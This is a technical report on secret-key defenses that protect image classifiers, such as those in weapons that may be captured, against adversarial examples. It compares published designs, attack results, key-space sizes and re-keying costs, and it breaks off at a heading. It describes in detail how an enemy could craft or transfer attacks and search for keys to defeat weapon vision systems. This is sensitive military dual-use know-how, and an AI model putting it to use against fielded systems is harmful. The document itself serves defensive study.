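# Secret-key defenses against adversarial attacks for weapons whose AI models may be captured

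## What capture gives an attacker and what a key is meant to withhold

A secret-key defense protects a neural network against inputs altered to fool it. The designer adds a step, in front of the network or inside it, that depends on a short random value called the secret key, and trains the network to work properly only with that key. An enemy may learn everything else about the system. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed an early design in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* and believed it was the first such defense based on cryptographic principles.

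A drone or missile that recognizes vehicles with a neural network carries that network on board. Some weapons crash, fail to detonate or are captured intact, and whoever recovers one can study it in a laboratory. The open research on secret-key defenses has little to do with weapons. It covers security cameras, self-driving cars and online image services, and researchers test the defenses on everyday photographs and handwritten digits. The capture problem is broadly the same, though an army's opponent probably has more money and patience than a camera maker's.

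### Weights, and what an enemy can do with them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table $W$ of fixed numbers, called weights, and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$ to the result. The output, $y = \sigma(Wx)$, is the next layer's input. In an image classifier, the first input is the image's pixel values. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The weights are set during training. Developers run labeled pictures through the network, compute a number called the loss that grows as the answers get worse, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this many thousands of times.

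A network's weights hold what it has learned. Enemies who copy them and know how the layers fit together (the architecture) can rebuild the classifier on their own computers and run it as often as they like. The weights can fit in a small file. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, set out to protect an image classifier with about 21.1 million weights, which take up about 84 megabytes at the usual four bytes each.

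An attacker who has the weights can look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the subject to the mid-2000s, when researchers altered messages to get them past spam filters. It grew into a large field after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could mislead the best image networks of the day.

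The standard method keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture so as to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its true label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the alteration. The condition under the maximum is the perturbation budget, which prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\epsilon$. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, which people hardly notice.

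The weights matter because they let the attacker compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and how steeply. In the attack called projected gradient descent, the attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, ran this attack for 50 rounds with steps of 2/255 against an undefended network. The network correctly classified 95.45% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on every image in their sample. MaungMaung and colleagues report the same result on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes.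 Their undefended network had a clean accuracy of 80.15%, but classified 0.00% of images correctly under attack (its robust accuracy). The budget was presumably 4/255, though the paper prints 4/225.

Pixel budgets simplify the real threat. Someone who wants to hide a truck from a drone can paint it or hang something on it, but cannot edit the values coming off the drone's sensor. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept this but argue that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though withstanding them does not guarantee that it will work in the field.

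### One captured unit and all its copies

A transfer attack is computed on one model and used against another. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a paper on putting keys into image classifiers, gives the example of a firm that uses the same network in a bank vault's security camera and a cheap home camera. An attacker may have no chance to experiment on the vault camera, but can buy the home camera, find out which alterations fool it, and use them at the bank.

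An altered image that fools one copy of a model also fools every identical copy, because copies with the same weights compute the same answer for the same image. An enemy who captures a single weapon can therefore use it to develop an attack that works against every unit still in service with the same model.

Training each copy separately gives only limited protection. Shumailov and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, then attacked one of each pair with images prepared on the other. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) cut accuracy from near 90% to 17.03% on the network used to prepare the images and to 24.22% on its twin. For a larger network, ResNet18, the same attack left accuracy at 18.05% on the source and 50.16% on the twin.

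How well an attack transfers between separately trained models depends heavily on the attack. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, cut the ResNet18 source's accuracy to 1.02% but left its twin at 88.20%. A stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, which in this setting changed pixels by as much as a quarter of their full range, cut the twin's accuracy to 15.00%. Coarse alterations tended to transfer better than finely fitted ones. A defender who relies on separate training alone should therefore worry about an opponent who can make coarse alterations, for example by painting a vehicle.

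Attackers who have captured nothing can also use transfer. They can train a surrogate for the target model on similar data and compute their attack on that. Attackers who have captured the model don't need a surrogate, because they can compute the attack on the model itself.

### Degrees of knowledge

Researchers classify attackers by what they know, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, does so in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture and have the training data but lack the weights.

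A secret key makes these terms ambiguous. AprilPyone and Kiya use "white-box" for an attacker who has the weights and the algorithm but not the key. MaungMaung and colleagues, working on a design derived from theirs, use "gray-box" for an attacker without the key. *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) uses "white-box" for an attacker who feeds in various inputs to work out the key. So two papers may both report robustness to white-box attacks but assume quite different attackers.

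*SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) most clearly separates knowing a keyed scheme from knowing its key, although it is about tracing generated images to the model that made them. A white-box attacker can optimize directly against a public detector. If the detector is keyed, the attacker may know the whole scheme and build surrogates with guessed keys, but cannot optimize against the true detector without the true key. Yao and Juarez class any attack on the true keyed detector as a compromise of the secret and leave it outside their claims. That is a fair way to set up an experiment, but it means that a good white-box result for a keyed defense gives a weapons buyer no evidence of how the defense would perform against an enemy who has read the key.

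### What makes a value fit to be a key

The reason for conceding so much to the attacker dates to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should withstand enemy capture and stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to adversarial defenses, and consider it unreasonable to rely on keeping the algorithm secret even when the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

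Withholding only the key could be enough because an attacker without it cannot compute the keyed step, and so cannot run the model as its owner does or take gradients through it. The most effective attacks, including adaptive attacks (designed by someone who knows how the defense works), assume that the attacker can approximate the target's output for any input (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*).

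The same paper distinguishes two ways a classifier can be robust in practice. Its decisions can be insensitive to small changes, or harmful changes can be too hard to find. Keyed defenses rely on the second. Harmful inputs still exist under every key, but the defender assumes that nobody can find them without it. This defense can fail even while the key stays secret. Rusu and colleagues broke an earlier keyed design by training a bypass network to replace the keyed step, without changing the captured weights.

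Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can justify doing so. They set three requirements, one of which this report widens to cover capture.

The secret should be short enough to fit in a protected chip, where an operator can erase or resend it far more easily than a whole model. It must also be long enough that an enemy cannot try every possible value. Rusu and colleagues use a 64-bit number, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Taran and colleagues called in principle for a key with at least as much randomness as the input image. In their experiments they settled for a key whose length equaled the number of pixels in the image, and they did not claim that this always met the requirement.

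The key must also be easy to replace. Carlini and colleagues want an efficient procedure for generating a new secret if the old one leaks. Picking a new random key is quick, but in these designs the network is trained to work with one particular key, and AprilPyone and Kiya replace theirs by retraining the model. Re-keying, which means replacing the key and everything that depends on it, therefore requires a training run and the delivery of new weights. How easy that is depends on how many weapons are in the field and how they can be reached.

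Finally, the enemy must not be able to recover the secret from what has been captured. Carlini and colleagues state this condition for an attacker who can only query the system, and they give an example of a secret that fails it. If the key is a fixed random list of numbers added to the network's output, anyone who knows the output without the key can subtract it from what the system returns and get the key. Capture makes the condition stricter, since the enemy may also hold the weights and the circuit board. Taran and colleagues concede that an attacker who sees the output of their keyed step can easily discover the key, or train a substitute for the step that doesn't need it. Partial leaks also do damage. Yao and Juarez found that the robustness of their scheme dropped sharply once a substantial fraction of its hidden task became known.

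### Four capture cases

The terms white-box and gray-box say too little about what an enemy carries away from a battlefield. Four cases cover the ground better.

1. *Copied weights.* The enemy reads the weights out of storage but does not get the key.
2. *Sealed unit.* The enemy has a working unit and can feed it inputs and record its responses, but cannot open it.
3. *Exposed key.* The enemy reads the key itself, and in all likelihood everything else on board.
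4. *Several keys.* The enemy holds one or more units, and the units still in service have different keys.

The published designs divide fairly cleanly among them. The table lists each with what its authors grant the attacker.

| Design | What the attacker has | What stays hidden | Capture case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taran and colleagues | Architecture, training data, the classifier's outputs | Key, and everything computed inside | Sealed unit |
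| Shumailov and colleagues, *The Taboo Trap* | Knowledge of the defense, freedom to try inputs | Which internal values set off the alarm | Sealed unit, several keys |
| Shumailov and colleagues, *Sitatapatra* | One unit, fully available for study | Keys of the other units | Several keys |
| AprilPyone and Kiya | Weights and algorithm | Key, and any output produced with it | Copied weights |
| Rusu and colleagues | Weights, architecture, training data, algorithm | A 64-bit number | Copied weights |
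| MaungMaung and colleagues | Most of the weights, training data, algorithm | Keys, plus the weights of the first and last layers | Copied weights, in part |

Two other papers consider attackers who have copied the model's weights. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) presents a scheme for detecting altered inputs. Its attacker knows the classifier and the keyed transformation, lacks only a fixed string of secret bits, and plans the attack by treating that string as a random draw from a set of plausible distributions. *SpanKey* (2026) concerns access control, which makes a network useless to people without the key, rather than robustness to altered images. The attacker it considers realistic has the weights but not the secret, and *SpanKey* acknowledges that such an attacker has feasible ways to bypass the keyed part.

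The 2023 design by MaungMaung and colleagues fits its row only loosely. It starts from a publicly available network, scrambles the input with a key, and retrains only two layers to match. These are the first layer, called the patch embedding, which turns small squares of the image into lists of numbers, and the last layer, called the classifier head, which produces the scores. Both layers are kept secret along with the key. With 7-by-7 patches, 768 channels and a thousand classes, they hold roughly 880,000 numbers, so the secret is much larger than a short key. It is also stored with the rest of the model unless the maker protects it separately. An enemy who copies everything in storage has more than the attacker in that paper, so the published accuracy figures do not cover this case.

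No design in the table protects a unit whose key the enemy has read, and Yao and Juarez state that key exposure is outside their scope. They add that a leaked secret for one image source compromises only that source, while a leaked global secret compromises the whole system. Similarly, if a group of deployed units shares one key (a key family), reading that key compromises every unit in it. *Sitatapatra* treats the captured unit as lost from the start. Its holder can build adversarial examples against it by ordinary optimization, and the key should stop those examples from working on units with other keys.

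How many units should share a key depends on cost. Taran and colleagues imagine a separate key, and so a separately trained classifier, for every self-driving car. *Sitatapatra* suggests an independent key for each bank that buys the camera and perhaps several dozen families for the mass market, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards have done. It considers individual keys impractical for units that sell for a few dollars. *The Taboo Trap* gives the example of a vendor with one version for the mass market and another for industrial use. Cheap drones built by the thousand look more like the mass-market products, and large missiles more like the cameras sold to banks.

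A real capture can also combine cases that the papers keep apart. An enemy who recovers a weapon intact may be able to read its weights and also run inputs through it with the correct key in place. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees an output produced with the correct key, yet they name self-driving cars as a use for the defense, and a thief could get such outputs from a stolen car that still runs. Taran and colleagues leave the opposite gap, because they let the attacker see outputs but rely on protected servers or special chips to hide the internal values. *SpanKey* relies on rate limits and user accounts to restrict queries, because unlimited queries could help an attacker estimate the secret. Those limits would not apply to an enemy with a working unit in a laboratory, who could run as many queries as time allows.

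## Scrambling the input with a secret key

The most direct keyed defenses leave the classifier's architecture alone and scramble each picture before it goes in. The designer picks a key $K$ and a keyed transformation $t(x,K)$, runs every training image through the transformation, and trains the network on the results:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(t(x,K)),\,y\big)$$

Once deployed, the system scrambles each incoming image with the same key and passes it to the network. AprilPyone and Kiya introduced the most widely copied version in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020). Their system scrambles altered and clean images the same way, so it doesn't need to detect tampering. The method has changed little since, and *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) still trains its networks this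 way.

If the defense works as intended, the network performs poorly on unscrambled images and on images scrambled with any other key, and an attacker who computes gradients using the wrong key changes the wrong pixels.

Many earlier defenses also processed the input, for example by compressing it or filtering out noise, and most failed. The processed image looked almost the same as the original, so attackers could compute their gradients as if the extra step did nothing. AprilPyone and Kiya argue that keyed scrambling avoids this weakness because a scrambled image doesn't resemble the original.

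Designers of these defenses often call the scrambling "encryption", but it is much weaker than the encryption that protects files and messages. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, call it perceptual encryption and contrast it with ciphers such as AES, which are the most secure option. A perceptually encrypted image is still a bitmap, so a learning algorithm can work on it directly. The technique came from people who wanted to send photographs through social networks without letting the provider see them. To protect against someone who has both a picture and its scrambled copy, Kiya and colleagues suggest using a different key for each image, but a classifier whose weights fit one key can't do that.

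### Four pixels by hand

For example, a block of four gray pixels might have brightness values 200 and 180 in the top row and 40 and 60 in the bottom row. The positions are numbered 0 to 3, left to right and top to bottom. The key seeds a random number generator, which in this example produces the order (2, 0, 3, 1). The value at position 0 then moves to position 2, the value at position 1 moves to position 0, and so on.

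| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 200 | 180 | 40 | 60 |
| Moves to position | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Scrambled value | 180 | 60 | 200 | 40 |

Suppose the network is a single unit with weights (3, −1, 1, −2), and a higher score means more confidence that the picture shows a truck. The unit takes the scrambled row as input, so its score is 3 × 180 − 60 + 200 − 2 × 40 = 600.

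An attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by at most 8. With the key, the attacker can work out that the four original pixels are multiplied by the weights 1, 3, −2 and −1. So the attacker darkens the first two pixels and brightens the last two, each by 8. The score falls by 8 × (1 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 56, to 544.

An attacker who has the weights but not the key might assume there is no scrambling. The weights 3, −1, 1 and −2 would then multiply the pixels in order, and the best attack would darken the first and third pixels and brighten the other two. On the real system, this raises the score by 24, to 624, and makes the unit more confident that the image shows a truck. Other wrong guesses do better or worse, but averaged over all 24 possible orders, an attack built on a guess leaves this unit's score unchanged.

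The scramble doesn't make the unit less sensitive, and the unit still loses 56 points under the right alteration. Four values can also be ordered in only 24 ways, so anyone could try them all. Anyone who saw both the original and the scrambled row could work out the order by comparing them, which is why the designers insist on hiding the output of the keyed step.

### Shuffling the whole image

Taran and colleagues rearranged all the pixels of an image in a single order set by a secret key. They wanted a transformation that doesn't depend on the training data, since an attacker who has the data could otherwise learn it. They also preferred one that is hard to invert or differentiate but didn't require it, and anyone who knows the order can easily invert a permutation.

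The defense was tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Both contain gray 28-by-28 images, so each image has 784 pixels, which can be put in about 10¹⁹³⁰ orders. Training used 55,000 images and testing used 1,000.

On MNIST, the attacks by Carlini and Wagner fooled the undefended classifier on nearly every image. Training the classifier on permuted images reduced the error rate under these attacks to between 8.64% and 14.53%, depending on the variant, but raised the error on unaltered digits from 1% to 3%. A simpler one-step gradient attack caused 92.10% errors without the permutation and 18.00% with it. On Fashion-MNIST, the permutation raised the clean error from 7.5% to 11.5% and reduced the errors under the Carlini and Wagner attacks from about 100% to between 12% and 14%.

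Permuted photographs were much harder to classify. AprilPyone and Kiya trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 images permuted in this way, and its clean accuracy was 65.16%, against 95.45% for the same network on ordinary images. On ImageNet, accuracy with whole-image permutation was 9.99%, and they dropped the method from their comparison.

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small filter over the picture and combine each pixel with its close neighbors. In a photograph, neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object, and differences between them mark edges and textures. Permuting pixels across the whole image moves neighbors far apart, so the filters can detect little of this structure.

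### Several keyed channels

The Geneva group tried to recover the lost accuracy by using several keys. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) gave each of several classifiers its own permutation, trained them separately, and added up their scores for each class. They call each key-classifier pair a channel. An attacker now has to change the combined result, and the classifiers' own mistakes partly cancel out.

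With a single channel, the clean error on CIFAR-10 was 47.03%. Five channels reduced it to 41.47%, and 25 channels to 39%. The undefended classifier had an error of 21%, so 25 channels recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost with a single channel. On MNIST, 25 channels cut the clean error from 2.83% to 1.4%.

They did much better with a gentler transformation. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns that range from broad shading to fine detail, with one number for the strength of each pattern. Flipping the sign of a number swaps the bright and dark parts of its pattern. In matrix form, channel $i$ receives

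$$t(x,K_i) = W^{-1}P_iWx$$

where $W$ is the cosine transform and $P_i$ is a keyed matrix that flips some of the signs. When the group flipped signs throughout the transformed image, they got errors close to those of pixel permutation. They then divided the numbers into four equal quarters, left the quarter with the broad shading alone, and had each classifier's key flip signs in only one of the other three. This distorts the picture but leaves its content easy to recognize.

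With three classifiers, one per quarter, the clean error on CIFAR-10 was 21.2%, almost the same as without a defense. With twelve classifiers it fell to 18.6%, and the three variants of the Carlini and Wagner attack produced errors between 20.79% and 23.43%. The results on MNIST were less encouraging. The variant that changes a few pixels strongly still caused errors of 16.7% or more, because its changes were as strong as the strokes of the digits.

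To deal with such isolated changes, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustification of Deep Net Classifiers by Key Based Diversified Aggregation with Pre-Filtering*, filter the image before classifying it. The filter compares each pixel with the median of the 3-by-3 window around it and replaces the pixel with the window's average if the two differ too much. They tested an attack that alters one, three or five pixels and needs no gradients. It caused error rates of 58% to 79% on an undefended VGG16 network. With the filter and nine keyed classifiers, the error rates were 8.3% to 9.1%, slightly below the undefended network's 10.7% on clean images. Because the filter targets this kind of attack, the keys may have contributed little to the improvement.

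The group's journal paper, *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), adds the options of combining the scores by majority vote or with another trained network, and of using a further key to choose which classifiers contribute to the decision. That key has few possible values unless there are many classifiers. For example, there are only 3,003 ways to pick 5 classifiers out of 15. The sign-flipping keys are much longer. On a 32-by-32 image, each covers a 16-by-16 quarter of the numbers, which makes 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns.

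The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of classifiers, though the defender can train them in parallel and tune each one less carefully. The defender must still hide everything computed inside the system, which is a bigger problem for a weapon than the extra training.

### Scrambling inside small blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya kept the whole classifier and the single key, but scrambled values only within square blocks of $M$ by $M$ pixels, leaving the blocks themselves in place. Every block gets the same scramble. A color pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, so each block holds $p = 3M^2$ values. They developed three transformations, in which $x(i,j,k)$ is value number $k$ in the block at row $i$ and column $j$.

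In pixel shuffling, the key generates a random order $v$ of the numbers from 0 to $p-1$, and each value moves to its new place:

$$x'(i,j,v_k) = x(i,j,k)$$

This is the operation from the four-pixel example, except that it can also swap color values, so one pixel's red value may become another pixel's blue value.

In bit flipping, nothing moves. The key generates a list $r$ of zeros and ones, half of each, and the system inverts every value marked with a one:

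$$x'(i,j,k) = \begin{cases} x(i,j,k) & r_k = 0 \\ x(i,j,k) \oplus 255 & r_k = 1 \end{cases}$$

The operation $\oplus$ flips each bit of one number where the other number has a one. All eight bits of 255 are ones, so the result is 255 minus the original value. If the key marks the first and last of the four pixels, the block 200, 180, 40, 60 becomes 55, 180, 40, 195.

The third transformation also marks half of the values, but it encrypts them instead of inverting them:

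$$x'(i,j,k) = \begin{cases} x(i,j,k) & r_k = 0 \\ \mathrm{Enc}(x(i,j,k),P) & r_k = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{Enc}$ is a format-preserving cipher called FFX, which turns a number into another number of the same length, and $P$ is a password. Each marked brightness value from 0 to 255 becomes a number from 0 to 999. The cipher might turn 200 into 713 and 60 into 42, so that the block reads 713, 180, 40, 42. The system then divides every value by the largest one to bring them into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike inversion, the cipher doesn't keep similar values close together, so 201 might become 58 even though 200 becomes 713. Because there are only 256 possible inputs, the system can encrypt them once and look up the results afterwards, which takes almost no computation.

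#### Why blocks preserve accuracy

Scrambling within blocks preserves accuracy because the blocks stay in place. A truck's outline still runs across the same blocks, and only the detail within each block changes. Every block is also scrambled the same way, so what the network learns about reading one block applies to the others.

The effect is clearest in networks that begin with a patch embedding, a layer that multiplies the list of values $b$ in each square of the image by a table of weights $E$. MaungMaung and colleagues shuffle the pixels within the same 7 by 7 squares that this layer reads. The shuffle replaces $b$ with $Qb$, where $Q$ is the matrix that reorders the values. If the layer uses $EQ^{\mathsf T}$ in place of $E$, its output is $EQ^{\mathsf T}Qb = Eb$, the same as before the shuffle, so in principle the network can perform as well as it did on unshuffled images.

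The filters of an ordinary convolutional network overlap the edges of the blocks and start at different points within them, so no single adjustment can compensate for the shuffle everywhere. This is probably why AprilPyone and Kiya still lost some accuracy with their 18-layer network. The same algebra also helps the enemy, because the bypass network that Rusu and colleagues used against the 4-by-4 version only had to compensate for the shuffle.

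#### Block size and its trade-offs

The table gives the designers' CIFAR-10 results for each block size. "Fooled" is the percentage of 1,000 correctly classified test images that the model misclassified after a projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 8/255. The attacker had the model's weights but used their own key instead of the secret one. Without the defense, the model's accuracy on clean images is 95.45%, and the attack fools it 100% of the time.

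| Block | Shuffling: clean accuracy | Shuffling: fooled | Flipping: clean accuracy | Flipping: fooled | Encryption: clean accuracy | Encryption: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 94.45 | 9.80 | 95.32 | 9.62 | 93.67 | 1.77 |
| 4 × 4 | 91.84 | 3.30 | 93.41 | 4.64 | 92.30 | 1.96 |
| 8 × 8 | 85.12 | 4.00 | 91.54 | 84.34 | 91.99 | 1.41 |
| 16 × 16 | 76.22 | 3.42 | 92.68 | 98.98 | 91.38 | 1.60 |

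Shuffling loses more accuracy as the blocks grow, which fits the explanation above. A 16-by-16 block covers a quarter of the image, so the method begins to resemble permuting the whole image. Flipping and encryption leave the pixels in place, so their clean accuracy falls much less.

Bit flipping fails badly at the two larger sizes, even against an attacker with the wrong key. The attacker computes alterations using one pattern of inversions, and they still work under another. This suggests the network responds to all the patterns in much the same way, so the key would protect very little.

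AprilPyone and Kiya recommend 4-by-4 blocks for all three methods. In their best-known result, encryption at that block size gave 92.30% accuracy on clean images and 91.48% under the gradient attack. Accuracy was still 64.86% at a budget of 32/255, which is large enough for the changes to be visible. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network with the defense reached 72.18% on clean images and 71.43% under attack at 8/255, compared with 73.70% on clean images without a defense.

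They compare these numbers with adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images to resist them. A fast version reached 83.80% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46.44% under attack. The comparison favors the keyed defense because the attacker of the adversarially trained network could compute exact gradients, while the attacker of the keyed network had to guess part of the function it was attacking.

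Clean accuracy also depends on how the defender trains. Rusu and colleagues trained a much larger network with 4-by-4 shuffling and a newer way of mixing training images, and reached 97.03%, more than 5 points above the original result.

### Counting the keys

A block with $p$ values has $p!$ possible orders, so that is the number of keys for shuffling. For flipping and encryption, the key only chooses which half of the values to change, so the number is

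$$\binom{p}{p/2} = \frac{p!}{(p/2)!\,(p/2)!}$$

A 2-by-2 color block has 12 values, so shuffling has 12! = 479,001,600 keys, or about 2²⁹, while flipping and encryption have only 924 each. A 4-by-4 block has 48 values, which gives 48!, or about 2²⁰³, keys for shuffling and about 2⁴⁵ for each of the other two.

The number of possible keys matters because an attacker who has the weights can test guesses. The attacker scrambles some labeled pictures with a guessed key, runs them through the captured network, and checks the answers against the labels. At a thousand guesses a second, trying every key for 2-by-2 shuffling would take five and a half days, and trying all 924 patterns for 2-by-2 flipping or encryption would take less than a second. For 4-by-4 flipping, the search would take one machine about a thousand years, though an army could use many machines. The 2²⁰³ orders for 4-by-4 shuffling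 are too many to search this way.

The key counts can overstate the protection in two ways. First, the key is a seed for a random number generator, which can't produce more orders than there are seeds. Rusu and colleagues used a 64-bit seed when they rebuilt 4-by-4 shuffling, so their version had at most 2⁶⁴ keys. Second, an attacker doesn't need the exact key if a nearby one gives useful gradients. The designers' own search got past 4-by-4 bit flipping this way, improving a guessed key by swapping its entries.

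AprilPyone and Kiya leave the encryption method's password out of the count of possible keys because, in their view, the attacker can assume any password.

### Fitting a small network to every image

In 2022 Rusu and colleagues proposed Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC), a keyed transformation far more complicated than a shuffle. For each image, the system trains a small network from scratch to reproduce that one image. The classifier then receives numbers from inside the small network instead of the image.

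The small network $\Phi_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, takes the position $p$ of a pixel and returns a color. Training makes the returned colors match the image:

$$\min_\phi \sum_p \big\|\Phi_\phi(p) - x(p)\big\|_2^2$$

The 64-bit key seeds a random number generator. The procedure for a CIFAR-10 image is as follows.

1. The generator sets the small network's starting weights. The network has five hidden layers of 256 units each, and the key gives the same starting weights for every image.
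2. The generator puts the 1,024 pixels in random order, in groups of 32. The network adjusts its weights after each group. It goes through the whole image 10 times, which makes 320 adjustments.
3. The system feeds each pixel position into the fitted network once more and records the 256 numbers that the middle hidden layer produces.
4. The recorded numbers form a new "image" of 32 by 32 positions with 256 values each instead of three, and the classifier works on that.

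The networks must all start from the same weights. Two networks that start from different weights can reproduce the same picture while their middle layers compute quite different numbers, and a classifier could learn little from a mix of these. With the same starting weights and pixel order, similar pictures give similar numbers, so the classifier can learn from them. Someone with a different key starts from different weights and gets numbers that the classifier handles poorly.

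The designers deliberately fit the small network only roughly to the images. When they trained it for 100 rounds and used its output layer, it reproduced the images precisely and the classifier's clean accuracy was 96.91%, but the defense offered no robustness. They chose 10 rounds and the middle layer as a compromise between speed and accuracy. This gave a clean accuracy of 93.08%, about 4 points below the 97.03% they got with 4-by-4 shuffling, using the same classifier and training method.

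Transforming one CIFAR-10 image with LINAC takes as much computation as classifying it with WideResNet-70-16, the very large network that Rusu and colleagues used, so the defense roughly doubles the computation for each decision. The number of passes through LINAC's small network grows with the number of pixels, from 10,240 for a CIFAR-10 image (1,024 pixels times 10 rounds) to about 3.3 million for a frame of 640 by 512 pixels. Rusu and colleagues left larger images to future work and suggested stopping the fit early when it is good enough. The current version would probably be too slow for a missile that must process many frames a second, whereas block scrambling adds almost no delay.

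### Attackers with the wrong key

The high accuracies under attack in this section come from the designers' own tests, in which the attackers did not have the correct key. The papers differ in how the attackers made up for this, which affects how far the accuracies can be trusted.

The Geneva group tested the keyed system with transfer attacks, which used gradients from an ordinary classifier to alter the images. In their 2020 paper, they also tried the altered images on an undefended classifier with the same architecture but different starting weights, and few of the images fooled it. Because the attack hardly works even on an undefended network, the keyed system's low error rates under it are weak evidence that the keys help.

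AprilPyone and Kiya tested a stronger attacker, who has the weights and can run each attack through the keyed step with a guessed key. Some of the attacks were poorly suited to a guessed key. The Carlini and Wagner attack, for example, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and a change that barely fools the network under one key is likely to fail under another. It fooled the 4-by-4 versions on less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10 images. Projected gradient descent, which makes changes as large as the limit allows, did better but still not well.

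The black-box attacks also scrambled the submitted images with the attacker's key instead of the defender's. A captured weapon that still works would use the defender's key, so the results don't cover that case.

Rusu and colleagues were more cautious and did not claim that their design, LINAC, is robust. Attacks they built without the key cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.08% to 35.32% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

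## Building the key into the network

A designer can use the key to shape the network's layers instead of scrambling the image. Two weapons with different keys then give much the same answers on ordinary images but process them differently. Designers hope that an image alteration developed on one weapon will fail on the other, or at least set off an alarm.

### Limits that ordinary images rarely cross

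*The Taboo Trap*, by Shumailov and colleagues, describes a defense that monitors activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, because altered images often produce unusually large ones. The designers run the training images through a network, record each layer's largest activation for each image, and set the layer's limit at a chosen percentile of these maxima. They then train the network further, penalizing every activation over its limit, until clean images rarely exceed one. In service, the system raises an alarm whenever an activation exceeds its limit. The key is the choice of limits and of the layers they apply to.

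In *Sitatapatra*, which builds on that design, Shumailov and colleagues replaced the simple limit with a polynomial. For each activation $x$ that leaves a convolutional layer, the system computes

$$f_k(x) = a_n x^n + \dots + a_1 x + a_0, \qquad g_k(x) = \begin{cases} f_k(x) & f_k(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The key consists of the degree $n$, the coefficients $a_0, \dots, a_n$ and the positive threshold $t$. During training, the designers add every $g_k$ to the loss, so the network learns to keep the polynomial below the threshold on clean images. After deployment, any $g_k$ above zero raises an alarm.

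One tested key requires $2x^2+3x+5$ to stay below 6. An activation of 0.1 gives 5.32 and passes, while 0.5 gives 7 and sets off the alarm. The polynomial reaches 6 at about $x = 0.28$. Activations in such networks are normally zero or more, because each layer turns negative numbers into zeros, so this key in effect rejects any activation above about 0.28. Another tested key, $0.1x^2-x+2<3$, allows activations up to about 10.9.

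A polynomial key holds less information than its coefficients suggest. A quadratic that opens upward stays below a threshold over a single range of values, and any two quadratics with the same range raise the same alarms. Doubling every number in a key, for example, does not change when the alarm sounds. More variety would have to come from different polynomials in different layers and channels. Shumailov and colleagues suggest this for large networks, but the keys they report testing are single polynomials.

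*Sitatapatra* also uses the key to scale channels. A convolutional layer applies many filters, and each filter produces its own map of the picture, called a channel. After each such layer $l$, a small added network called the guard computes

$$h(x_l) = x_l \cdot \big(\gamma_l \cdot \mathrm{pool}(x_l)\,\phi_l\big)$$

Here $x_l$ is the layer's output, and $\mathrm{pool}$ reduces each channel to its average. The trained table $\phi_l$ turns those averages into a score for each channel. The list $\gamma_l$ holds one constant per channel, drawn at random between 0 and 1 with the key as the seed. The guard multiplies each channel by its score and its constant, which strengthens some channels and weakens others.

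Networks with different constants should settle on different weights during training, so their gradients should point in different directions. But training could also cancel the constants. If $\gamma_l$ halves a channel, doubling the matching column of $\phi_l$ undoes the halving exactly. The guard makes two networks different only to the extent that training doesn't cancel the constants.

### What sets off the alarm

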